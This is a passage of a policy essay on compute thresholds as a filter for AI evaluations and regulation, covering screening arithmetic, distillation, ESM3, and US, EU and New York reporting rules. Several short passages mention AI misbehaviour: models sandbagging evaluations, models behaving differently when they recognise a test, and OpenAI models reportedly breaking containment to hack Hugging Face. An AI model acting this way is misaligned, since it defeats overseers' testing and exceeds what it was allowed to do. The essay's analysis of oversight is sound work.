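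The evidence for this reply is mostly about which models gain a dangerous capability first. As Transformer observes, the most advanced language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so a dangerous capability that no model yet has will probably appear first in a very large one. But better algorithms could bring the same capability to smaller models a year or two later, a problem the article deliberately leaves aside.

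*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examines whether developers with a small fixed budget will catch up with the frontier. It finds that the gap in loss shrinks, while the frontier's lead on some other measures grows forever. Neither result settles how the law should use a compute threshold, because danger depends on what a model can do, not on how far it is behind the frontier. Models built on a small budget could fall further behind every year and still become good enough to help someone make a pathogen.

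Part of the disagreement is about which risks the law is meant to address. Tech Policy Press' *Bigger Might Not Be Better* imagines a government that screens asylum applications with a fairly small language model. A biased refusal could deny someone protection, however little compute went into the model. Heim and Koessler would deal with such cases through rules on how organisations use AI, and say most requirements in a full body of AI law should not depend on compute. The asylum example is therefore a good reason not to make compute the general test of harmful AI, but a much weaker objection to using it as a filter for models that might help with a biological attack.

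### Aiming the expensive tests

A thorough evaluation takes specialists, time and extensive access to the model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that more than 200 models exceeded 10^23 operations when it was written, compared with two in 2017. For a regulator, testing them all would have been about ten times as much work as testing only the 20 or so above 10^25.

The burden of evaluating every model would also fall very unevenly on developers. Suppose a full evaluation costs $500,000, an invented figure. On Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million for 10^25 operations, a training run of 10^23 operations would cost about $70,000, so the evaluation would cost about seven times as much as the training. It would add about 7 per cent to the cost of a run at 10^25 operations, and less than 1 per cent at 10^26. This is why Transformer argues that abandoning compute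 thresholds and testing every model directly would hurt start-ups.

The EU already uses a numerical threshold to select online platforms for closer scrutiny. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks they create.

All of this shows that regulators need some way to choose, but compute is only one candidate. If automated testing brought the price of a useful evaluation down to $5,000, it would add just 7 per cent to the cost of training even at 10^23 operations, and a quick test of every model might make a better filter than compute. The case for compute therefore depends on how it compares with the alternatives. Heim and Koessler ranked 11 possible metrics on seven features. Six of the metrics and five of the features show the pattern:

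| Metric | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Measurable before development | Externally verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No | Medium |
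| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium |

*Effective compute* is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, much as economists adjust wages for inflation. Researchers have not agreed on how to calculate it, and Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use it yet.

Several of the 11 metrics correlate more strongly with risk than compute does, but compute is the only one that is easy to measure, hard to circumvent, easy for outsiders to verify and measurable before development. A filter needs these qualities more than the later stages do, because it comes first and applies to everyone.

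The rankings are a first pass based on judgement, and some are open to dispute. The "high" rating for difficulty of circumvention looks generous given the techniques Pistillo and Villalobos later described, such as distillation. Heim and Koessler chose it because cutting compute while using the same methods produces a weaker model, but a developer who wants to avoid a threshold can change the methods.

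*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats compute as one possible way to decide which companies a policy covers, and mentions the number of users as another. Governor Newsom had requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. It calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and says lawmakers should choose them by first deciding what the policy is for. Its examples of what a threshold might trigger are disclosure, third-party assessment and the reporting of harmful incidents, all of which suit a filter. The report also recommends that lawmakers be able to replace the metric as well as update the number. This would matter a good deal if Hooker turned out to be right, because updating the number would not help if compute had stopped tracking risk.

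In June 2026, Joshua Achiam criticised rules based on FLOP and Yo Shavit defended them as protection for small models. Both have worked at OpenAI. The US government was restricting access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI that month, and the technology analyst Benedict Evans complained that officials were banning and unbanning products "with no process or transparency". Evans (2026) also criticised the safety advocates who had asked for restrictions. A fixed compute threshold would appeal to a developer far below it in those conditions.

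The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups. Its *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* argues that many of the thresholds in AI proposals fail to exempt the small developers they were meant to spare, partly because small teams in this industry build costly models. Falling computing prices make the problem worse. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $10 million in 2030, within reach of many more companies.

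Shavit's point was about small models, however, while the investors are worried about small companies, so both can be right. A threshold of 10^26 operations exempts a model trained with 10^23, but it still covers a start-up of 30 people that raises enough money to train a very large one. Whether that is a flaw depends on the purpose of the law, since a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small firm trains it.

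### What evaluations can establish

An evaluation tests what a trained model can do, while compute measures only the resources used to train it. An evaluator can give the model software with a known flaw and see whether it finds the flaw. Even a mediocre test can distinguish a storm forecaster from a chatbot trained with the same amount of compute. This is the intuitive case for the fourth premise, and it is hard to dispute when the differences between models are large.

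Capability evaluations have a smaller advantage over compute for finer distinctions. Heim and Koessler rank the correlation between capability evaluations and risk as "medium to high", only slightly above the "medium" they give compute. A capability does not necessarily lead to harm, for the same reasons that weaken the last link in the chain from compute to risk.

Evaluations are also difficult to do well. Small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's answer considerably. Researchers have competing benchmarks for the same skill and no agreed standard, so the choice of benchmark can affect the result. Some tests, such as those for help with biological weapons, require rare expertise and sensitive information. Outside evaluators need far more access than developers have usually wanted to give. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2025 of a "lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation",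 which makes evaluations a weak basis for settling legal duties.

Most of these faults make a model look less capable than it is, although test questions that leak into the training data make it look more capable. If a low score on a known test brought lighter duties, a company might train its model to do badly on that test while keeping the skill. Researchers call deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*, and Heim and Koessler warn that a deceptive model might do it without any instruction from the company.

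Since 2024, developers and independent researchers have both reported that advanced models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, and even mention it in their written reasoning. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, evaluators learn less about how it will behave in ordinary use. These reports make it harder to trust a reassuring result, particularly for capabilities such as deception, though they do not show that models routinely hide dangerous skills.

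Defenders of the argument accept most of these criticisms and respond that evaluations can improve. Heim and Koessler want evaluators to fine-tune a model and try other enhancements, so that they see its full abilities before anyone else does. They also want the tests repeated periodically as new techniques appear, and supplemented with broader risk assessments. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points to early work on common guidelines at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but concludes that the best current evaluations are subjective and cannot reliably predict what a model will do in use.

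The reply is more convincing when a test finds a dangerous capability than when it finds none, because the absence of a capability is much harder to prove than its presence. Suppose one in five models above a threshold is dangerous, and a test detects half of the dangerous ones with no false alarms. A clean result then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 20 per cent to about 11 per cent.

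### If the fourth premise is weak

The argument relies on evaluations both to identify dangerous models that need further measures and to release harmless ones from scrutiny. Weak evaluations can still serve the first purpose reasonably well, but not the second, which makes it hard to know what to do when the tests find nothing. The other three premises are unaffected, so the law can still use compute to determine which developers must notify the government and submit their models for testing.

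Heim and Koessler want the precautions triggered by a compute threshold to be temporary. But if no available test can prove the precautions unnecessary, they stay in place. The threshold then determines the duty in practice, whatever the law says about later evidence, even though the legislature designed it as a filter.

Distrusting evaluations does not make compute a better measure of risk, and someone who thinks both are poor measures could reasonably want fewer duties for everyone. But a legislature that still wants to guard against a catastrophe has to base the duties on something, and a compute threshold at least lets developers know for certain before training begins whether the duties apply.

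Heim and Koessler generally oppose using compute to decide which safety measures are ultimately necessary, but they make an exception for thresholds so high that they affect only a few companies with ample resources. They also hold that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds, so on their principles a threshold should be higher when more legal consequences depend on it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, draws the opposite conclusion from similar uncertainty. It prefers a low threshold because nobody knows how much compute it takes to reach dangerous capabilities. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains a proposal to prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Llama 3.1 405B used about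 38 times as much compute as that limit allows. The limit makes sense only if missing a dangerous model would be far worse than burdening harmless ones, which is what Heim and Koessler worry about.

A legislature that distrusts evaluations but does not want a ban could impose a few lasting duties based on compute alone, such as protecting the model against theft and reporting serious incidents. Evaluations could add to those duties but not remove them. Compute would then have more legal weight than Heim and Koessler want, and some developers of harmless models would have to pay for security they don't need. The case for exempting those developers from these duties will get stronger only as evaluators get better at showing what a model cannot do.

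## How a two-stage screen works and which models it misses

How well a first filter protects the public depends on which models reach the evaluation and how often the evaluation is right. Doctors screen for many diseases this way, with a cheap test for everyone and a thorough one for the people it flags. The same arithmetic for two imperfect tests in a row applies equally well to AI models.

The *sensitivity* of a test is the share of dangerous models that it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the share of harmless models that it flags. A model is "dangerous" here if the law must cover it to serve its purpose. A test with low sensitivity therefore makes the law under-inclusive, and a test with a high false positive rate makes it over-inclusive.

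### The arithmetic of two tests

In a hypothetical group of 100 models, 10 are dangerous. A compute threshold flags 9 of the dangerous models and 21 of the 90 harmless ones. Its sensitivity is 90 per cent (9/10), and its false positive rate is about 23 per cent (21/90).

If the threshold determines legal status, all 30 flagged models come under full safety duties, even though 21 of them are harmless. The threshold flagged fewer than a quarter of the harmless models in the group, but harmless models outnumber dangerous ones by nine to one, so the harmless models flagged by mistake outnumber all the dangerous models.

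If the threshold is a filter, evaluators test the 30 models before the full duties apply. Suppose the evaluation is right 90 per cent of the time, for dangerous and harmless models alike. The full duties then apply, on average, to 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 dangerous models and 21 × 0.1 = 2.1 harmless ones.

When a model has to fail both tests before the duties apply, the rates multiply:

overall sensitivity = 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81

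overall false positive rate = 0.233 × 0.10 ≈ 0.023

Both rates fall because the evaluation releases nearly 19 harmless models and about one dangerous model that the determinant would have kept under the duties. The evaluation therefore reduces safety as well as costing money. An evaluation that can only release models also cannot catch any that the threshold did not flag.

A legislature can catch the dangerous models that the threshold misses by lowering it. Suppose a lower threshold flags all 10 dangerous models, along with 45 harmless ones.

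| | Dangerous models under full duties | Harmless models under full duties | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold, determinant | 9 | 21 | 0 |
| Higher threshold, filter | 8.1 | 2.1 | 30 |
| Lower threshold, determinant | 10 | 45 | 0 |
| Lower threshold, filter | 9 | 4.5 | 55 |

The first and last rows are the fairest to compare because both put 9 dangerous models under full duties. The determinant also puts 21 harmless models under those duties, while the filter does so for only 4 or 5. But the filter requires 55 evaluations, which would cost $27.5 million at the invented price of $500,000 each.

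### Why a filter should have a lower threshold than a determinant

Moving from the higher threshold to the lower one flags one more dangerous model and 24 more harmless ones. If the threshold alone determines legal status, all 24 harmless models come under full duties. When it is used as a filter, most of them are cleared by the evaluation, so only 2.4 more harmless models come under full duties, and the larger burden is the 25 extra evaluations.

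Let *V* be the value of bringing one more dangerous model under the duties, *B* the cost of full duties for a harmless model, and *C* the cost of an evaluation. Lowering the threshold of a determinant pays when

V > 24B,

and lowering the threshold of a filter pays when

0.9V > 25C + 2.4B.

If full duties cost $5 million per model and evaluations cost $500,000, a determinant's threshold should be lowered only if *V* exceeds $120 million, while a filter's should be lowered if *V* exceeds about $27 million. A legislature that put *V* at $50 million would therefore choose the lower threshold for a filter and the higher one for a determinant, even though its view of the danger is the same in both cases.

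On these figures, the two conditions meet and the advantage disappears when an evaluation costs about 77 per cent as much as full duties. Above that point, testing whether a model is exempt is so expensive that a lower threshold suits a determinant better than a first filter. A duty to publish a short document would fall into this range, since almost any serious evaluation costs more than writing one.

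The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warns in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) that defining frontier models too broadly puts unnecessary regulation on relatively benign ones. This is a much stronger objection to a threshold that decides legal status by itself than to one used as a first filter. A filter that is too broad mostly wastes evaluators' time, provided the evaluations are quick and the duties that apply until they are finished are light.

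A lower threshold can't make up for a poor evaluation. If the tests find only half of the dangerous models they examine, the filter with the lower threshold leaves 5 of the 10 under full duties, compared with 9 for the determinant with the higher threshold. The 90 per cent figure may also be too high for the model that only the lower threshold flags. A model that became dangerous with unusually little compute probably did so in an unusual way, perhaps through specialised data, and evaluators may not have a suitable test for it.

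### The model that nobody tests

A two-stage screen can be no more sensitive than its threshold. Even if more spending on testing made the evaluation perfect, the screen with the higher threshold would catch only 9 of the 10 dangerous models, because the tenth would never be evaluated.

Wrongly excluding a model at the compute threshold is harder to correct than a wrong test result, because the regulator may have no record of the model. When evaluators wrongly clear a model, they at least know that it exists and have a record of what they tried, so they can test it again when better methods appear.

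Officials can also bring such a model into the screen by designating it, as the EU allows. Suppose they learn about the tenth model half the time, designate it and send it to the same evaluation. The expected number of dangerous models under full duties rises from 8.1 to 8.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 8.55. The developer had no duty to tell officials about the model, so a power of designation adds very little unless they have another source of information about smaller models.

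### What Anthropic and California have reported

The example's 90 per cent sensitivity may be too high for the thresholds now in force. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that most of the Claude models the company released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations. If so, a threshold of 10^26 would send only a minority of a leading developer's new models to an evaluation.

McCandlish gave no totals for individual models, so outsiders have to take the claim on trust. The claim also supports Anthropic's case for a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. But that threshold would bring more of Anthropic's own models under the law, so there is less reason than usual to suspect that the claim is self-serving.

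The disclosure is evidence about coverage but provides little direct evidence about sensitivity. Developers release cheaper, smaller models alongside their best ones, and a law aimed at catastrophes might reasonably exclude many of them. Calculating the sensitivity of the 10^26 threshold requires knowing how many of the models below it are dangerous. If the threshold flagged only 4 of every 10 dangerous models, even a perfect evaluation of the flagged models would leave the other 6 unexamined.

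The disclosure also doesn't show that compute has stopped tracking capability. Anthropic's largest models may still be its most capable, in which case the threshold is too high and lawmakers could fix the problem by lowering it. They would need a different measure only if the most dangerous models were spread widely across the range of compute.

According to McCandlish, a California state review found that, because of the compute threshold, the law did not cover incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported in July 2026 that OpenAI models had broken out of containment during internal evaluations and hacked into Hugging Face's systems.

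Governor Newsom ordered the review in September. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the review is titled "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", and the state's Government Operations Agency prepared it with the Office of Emergency Services and outside experts. It is dated 16 November, and Newsom released it two days later.

The threshold was probably not the only obstacle to reporting the attack. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out that SB 53 also sets a high bar for the incidents that developers must report. Under the law, a catastrophic risk involves at least 50 deaths, a chemical or biological weapon, or losses from theft or damage above $1 billion. In his order, Newsom asked the agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent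 hackings, which suggests that the law does not already cover them all.

Incident reporting under SB 53 thus also depends on two tests in a row, first whether the model is large enough and then whether the incident is serious enough. Lowering the threshold alone would bring developers of smaller models under the law, but they still might not have to report a similar attack. If California widened the definition of an incident without lowering the threshold, developers would have to report such an attack only when it involved a very large model.

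Most of the recommendations reported in the press would strengthen the evaluation. The state would license independent verification organisations, which would assess models throughout their development and give regulators unredacted findings. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the review also suggests state officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that auditors don't depend on AI companies for business. The recommendations would also cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

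These changes could make the tests much better without subjecting any more models to them. Press accounts differ on who would have to follow the new standards. Random Lengths News, a Los Angeles-area newspaper, writes of "all AI companies", while UA.News refers to major developers of advanced models. The difference matters a great deal for a two-stage screen because it determines which companies the evaluators can examine. The recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts, and members could begin proposing bills on 7 December 2026.

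### Compute spent after training

A threshold based on training ignores the extra work that a model can do on each answer. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice attach no duties to the computation a model uses while in use. In his example, a capability takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in a model that makes repeated attempts or reasons at length. These figures are illustrative, but they agree with Pistillo and Villalobos's general estimate that extra computation per answer can substitute for about a 100-fold increase in training computation.

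Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that the exchange can go much further in mathematics and programming, where using 100,000 to 1 million times more computation per answer usually corresponds to using 1,000 to 10,000 times less in training. A model trained with 10^23 operations might then match one trained with 10^26 on a programming problem. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, the enhanced answer would cost at least $1,000. A customer who wants help with a spreadsheet wouldn't pay that, but a criminal looking for a serious flaw in a bank's software might. Cyberattacks depend on programming skill, so the estimated training savings are largest in a field where missing a model could do damage.

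Adding this computation to the total looks like the obvious repair, but the arithmetic is unhelpful. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, since the computer does not have to adjust the model. Consider a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, which takes about 10^24 operations. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes

2 × (7 × 10^10) × 1,000 = 1.4 × 10^14 operations.

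An answer that uses a thousand times more computation takes 1.4 × 10^17 operations, about one seven-millionth of the training compute. Adding that to the training total would not change which thresholds the model meets, however much better the answer was.

Counting the computation used for every customer's answer causes a different error, because a model can then cross the threshold through use alone, without becoming more capable. The model would go from 10^24 operations to the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 64 billion ordinary answers, which would take about 21 months at 100 million answers a day.

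A regulator could instead measure the capability by giving evaluators a large compute budget when they test a model. This works well for models above the training threshold, but it misses smaller models because nobody has a legal reason to test them.

Ansari therefore accepts training compute as a "pre-screen" and wants separate controls on models in use. He reviewed 20 methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement, and judged that commercial providers already had the underlying technology for 15 of them in production. But his rating covers only whether the technology exists. He found none of the methods adequate against a state with advanced capabilities running its own model. The methods are also much less effective when people run a model on their own computers, because no provider can monitor how much computation they use.

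Regulators could ask cloud companies to identify customers who buy unusual amounts of computation. This is fairly easy for training, which involves a few large customers and long jobs. It is harder for the use of finished models, which involves enormous numbers of small requests, many of them from other software, and inspecting those requests intrudes on users' privacy. The California review includes a narrower idea that, according to CalMatters, would require developers to disclose how much computation they use to automate AI development. The state would then have a figure for one important use of finished models, regardless of how much computation went into training them.

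### Models that inherit their abilities

A developer can distill a model by training it on the outputs of an existing "teacher" model, including one built by someone else. Much of the computation behind the distilled model's skills went into training the teacher, and a law that counts only the distilled model's own training compute leaves that out.

In July 2026 senior American officials accused Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, and other Chinese companies of distilling American models. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, called this stealing. Transformer noted that nobody outside the company knows how much of Kimi's ability comes from distillation and how much from its developers' ingenuity. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had almost certainly used advanced Nvidia chips, so Kimi K3 may have required a great deal of training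 compute of its own. The case shows how hard it is to trace a model's origins, but it does not prove that the model fell below a compute threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos found another gap when the teacher is also below the threshold, because neither the AI Act nor the executive order made clear whether developers had to count reuse in that case. For example, a teacher might be trained with 6 × 10^24 operations and its student with 5 × 10^24. Each is below 10^25, but 1.1 × 10^25 operations contributed to the student's abilities. If the teacher belongs to a competitor that keeps its figures secret, the student's developer could not calculate that total even if the law required it.

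A regulator could multiply the compute of every distilled model by ten as a rough correction. A student model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations would then count as 2 × 10^25 and cross the EU's threshold, but so would many harmless student models. This would mainly add to the evaluators' work if the threshold were only a first filter, but it would be hard to defend if the threshold determined legal status, because the correction would then impose permanent duties based on a guess.

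Fine-tuning raises a similar problem on a smaller scale. It usually does not greatly increase a model's general abilities, but Pistillo and Villalobos show that it can significantly improve performance on narrow tasks. One of their examples is Minerva, which Google fine-tuned on mathematical data. In all the examples they plot, fine-tuning took less than 10 per cent as much compute as the original training. Their 15 per cent cut-off for counting fine-tuning is based on general performance, so a developer could teach a model one dangerous skill while staying below both that cut-off and the compute threshold.

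### ESM3 and the limits of a lower number

Specialised models can escape the filter even without enhancement. ESM3, for example, is a family of protein models. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, its three-dimensional structure or keywords for its function, and the model fills in the rest. Researchers can use it to design new proteins and test many variants on a computer before making any in a laboratory. This is valuable for medicine, but it could also help someone trying to design a pathogen.

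In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. They call these judgements subjective, and they cite Peppin and colleagues, who think present biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real danger. ESM3 counts as a dangerous model that the law misses only if Qureshi and colleagues are right about the risk, but even someone who doubts them might want the model evaluated.

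The AI Act's heaviest model duties apply only to *general-purpose* models. The Commission's guidelines suggest two signs of such a model: training compute above 10^23 operations and the ability to generate language. ESM3 lacks the second because it generates proteins, so the duties don't appear to cover it. The guidelines also list models of weather or physical systems as examples that fall outside the class. Qureshi and colleagues consider the Act itself ambiguous about whether a biology model can qualify, since it never defines "significant generality" and a model can be quite general within biology.

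The 10^25 threshold applies only to general-purpose models. Lowering it to 10^24 would therefore not cover ESM3, which is not general-purpose. The Commission could not designate ESM3 either, because only general-purpose models are eligible, even though the Act lists biological sequences among the kinds of data the Commission may consider when it designates a model.

Compute would be a problem even without the language test. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10^24 operations for the smallest ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters and, by their account, 771 billion training tokens. Those numbers do not fit together. The usual formula gives

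6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 operations

for one pass through the data. The higher figure probably belongs to the largest ESM3, with 98 billion parameters, for which a single pass gives about 4.5 × 10^23 and a little over two passes would give the published total.

The correction makes the miss more serious, because anyone can download the smallest ESM3, while users can reach the larger ones only through the developer's own service, which filters requests for safety. Qureshi and colleagues say that all three models have the same core functions, although they expect the larger ones to do better on harder tasks. The executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models. The largest ESM3, at 1.07 × 10^24, would have exceeded it about tenfold, but the downloadable version would have used only about a fifteenth of the threshold, assuming one pass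 through the training data.

To flag that version, a legislature would need to set a threshold for biological models at around 10^21 operations, a level university laboratories could cross with ordinary research. It could instead ignore compute and flag biological models that have certain abilities or whose training data included dangerous viruses. Either way, evaluators would need different tests, because ESM3 doesn't take requests in human language. They can't ask it for instructions and grade the reply, as they do with a chatbot.

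### A bill with a compulsory evaluation

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require American developers to put their "advanced" AI systems through an evaluation before bringing them to market. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill in September 2025. It defines advanced systems as those trained with more than 10^26 operations.

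A developer whose system crossed the threshold would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which oversees the national nuclear weapons laboratories and is used to classified work. The department could ask for the system's code, training data and parameters. Its staff would test the system, including by attacking its safeguards, and send the developer a report on the risks. A developer that refused could not deploy the system, and would be fined at least $1 million a day for deploying it anyway.

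The evaluation is compulsory, but the bill sets no pass mark. Its ban on deployment depends only on whether the developer has cooperated, so the bill would still let a developer that cooperated fully release a system after an alarming report. The department would use the results to draft a plan for permanent federal oversight and send it to Congress. The threshold therefore triggers one duty, to submit to testing, and the results would impose no further duty on the developer.

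Like any filter with a high threshold, the bill can miss capable models. A system trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is outside the definition, whatever it can do. If McCandlish is right about Anthropic's models, most of those released in 2026 could have been sold without going through the department's programme.

The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee and had not become law by early December 2026. It will lapse if the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 without passing it. By December, attention had moved to newer proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious frontier AI bills before Congress, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill is not among them. All three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department run the evaluations and would let the government block a model it found dangerous.

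## Notification and registration as the lightest consequence

The lightest duty a law can attach to a compute threshold is to give the government information about a model or its developer. Under *notification*, the developer reports that it is training a model or plans to. Under *registration*, the company puts its name, owners and contact details on an official list. Neither requires the developer to change the model or prove that it is safe.

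Governments want this information because a training run is hard to see from outside. A data centre looks much the same whether its chips are training a frontier model or answering customers' questions, and a company can use a model internally for months before announcing it. The developer knows from the start that the run exists, who controls it, how much compute it will use and how well the company guards the result against theft, while the state often knows none of this. The state would learn very different amounts under three designs, from Washington, Brussels and New York.

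### The American reporting rule

Section 4.2 of the 2023 executive order required the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing, or showing an intention to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these models partly by their capabilities, such as making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons, but the duty to report depended on technical conditions, initially set at 10^26 operations.

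The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs American export controls, published a proposed procedure in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, that September. It covered four subjects:

- training under way or planned, and the protection of the training process against attack
- who owns and holds the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they protect them
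- the results of red-team tests, in which experts try to make the model misbehave, and the measures taken in response
- anything else that bears on the model's safety and reliability or on national security.

Every quarter, a company would have emailed the bureau if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. A notice due on 15 April, for instance, would cover plans up to 15 October. The bureau would then send questions on the four subjects, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any request for clarification. A company that stopped such training would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

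The rule required developers to report the results of any red-team tests they ran but did not require them to run any, so a developer that tested less would have had less to disclose.

The trigger was worded more broadly than the order's definition. It covered "any AI model training run" above the threshold, so the company training a storm forecaster with 2 × 10^26 operations would apparently have had to send a notice. But most of the follow-up questions were about dual-use foundation models, and the company could have answered those in a few lines.

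Owners of very large computing clusters would have had to report too, if the cluster could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at exactly that speed would reach the training threshold in

10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days,

and in about 29 days if it ran at a more realistic 40 per cent of its maximum. Reports on clusters would therefore have shown officials which companies were able to train a model above the threshold, and given them something to compare with the notices. They had little else to go on. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the American and European rules both rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

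The bureau estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all companies together, and thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. With 15 companies, each would spend about 333 hours a year, which at an illustrative $200 an hour would cost about $67,000. That is about 0.1 per cent of the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimate for renting the chips for one run at the threshold. The bureau was defending its own proposal and may have underestimated the hours, but ten times as many would still cost only about 1 per cent of the rental cost.

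The quarterly duty never began. The proposed rule was still not final in mid-November 2024, according to the entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI laws. President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025. The government did collect one round of answers through a compulsory survey that the bureau sent to companies in January 2024.

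### The European two-week notice

Article 52(1) of the EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model meets the Act's condition for systemic risk. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations meets this condition. The developer must notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will. The notice must include the information needed to show this, which for a model above the threshold is mainly the compute estimate.

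The deadline falls early because of the words "learns that it will". A company that decides on 20 April to train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, starting on 1 May, must notify the Commission by 4 May, when training has barely begun. Under the American proposal, a company that decided the same day on a run of 3 × 10^26 operations would just have missed the April notice. It could have waited until 15 July to give notice and answered the bureau's questions in mid-August, by which time a ten-week run would have ended.

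In the short European notice, a developer reports that its model meets the compute threshold. Meeting the threshold also brings the model under the Act's heaviest model duties, unless the developer successfully contests the presumption. A developer just above the threshold therefore has a strong reason to use the Commission's 30 per cent margin of error in its own favour and not notify.

If the European Commission discovers an unreported model with systemic risk, it can designate the model without a notification. It can also fine developers that break their duties up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk, so the public learns part of what developers report.

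### New York's register of developers

New York will register companies instead of models. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists the register as one of the main differences from California's SB 53. The register applies to large frontier developers, which both states define by compute and revenue.

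The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), bars such a company from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model even partly in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of administering the law. Companies file their statements with DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), the state opened an online registration portal on 10 November 2026, and companies have until 1 January to use it.

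The codified text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* lists what a statement must contain. The company gives its names, its main address, its offices in the state and three contacts for officials. A privately held company names everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded company names only owners of 50 per cent or more, and most such companies have no owner that large. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the reported facts change materially.

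None of the listed items describes a model. The register will show which companies build frontier models in New York and who owns the private ones, but not whether a training run is under way, how large it is or how the company protects it. A registered company can apparently begin another run without filing anything new. DIGIT may ask for more, because a statement must contain whatever information the office requires. It will also learn about security and risk from the same companies' other duties under the Act, which are considerably heavier than registration. These include publishing a safety framework and providing, every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models.

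The Act sets no fixed fee, and the department divides the cost of running the scheme among the registered companies. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ* puts the state's budget for carrying out the Act at $10.4 million. If that were the annual cost and five companies shared it equally, each would pay about $2.1 million, about thirty times the estimated cost of the American paperwork. The figure of five companies is hypothetical, and the section does not explain what the shares are proportional to, but a developer's share could easily exceed the cost of completing the form.

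A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. DIGIT can also collect the unpaid share, which removes the obvious reason not to register. According to Infobae, a spokeswoman for the state gave no details of how it would act against companies that do not register.

Nobody may operate without a filing, but the register differs from a licensing scheme because the section does not let DIGIT reject a complete statement on the ground that the developer's model is dangerous. A company that identifies itself and pays may operate.

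### When a wrong number costs only a form

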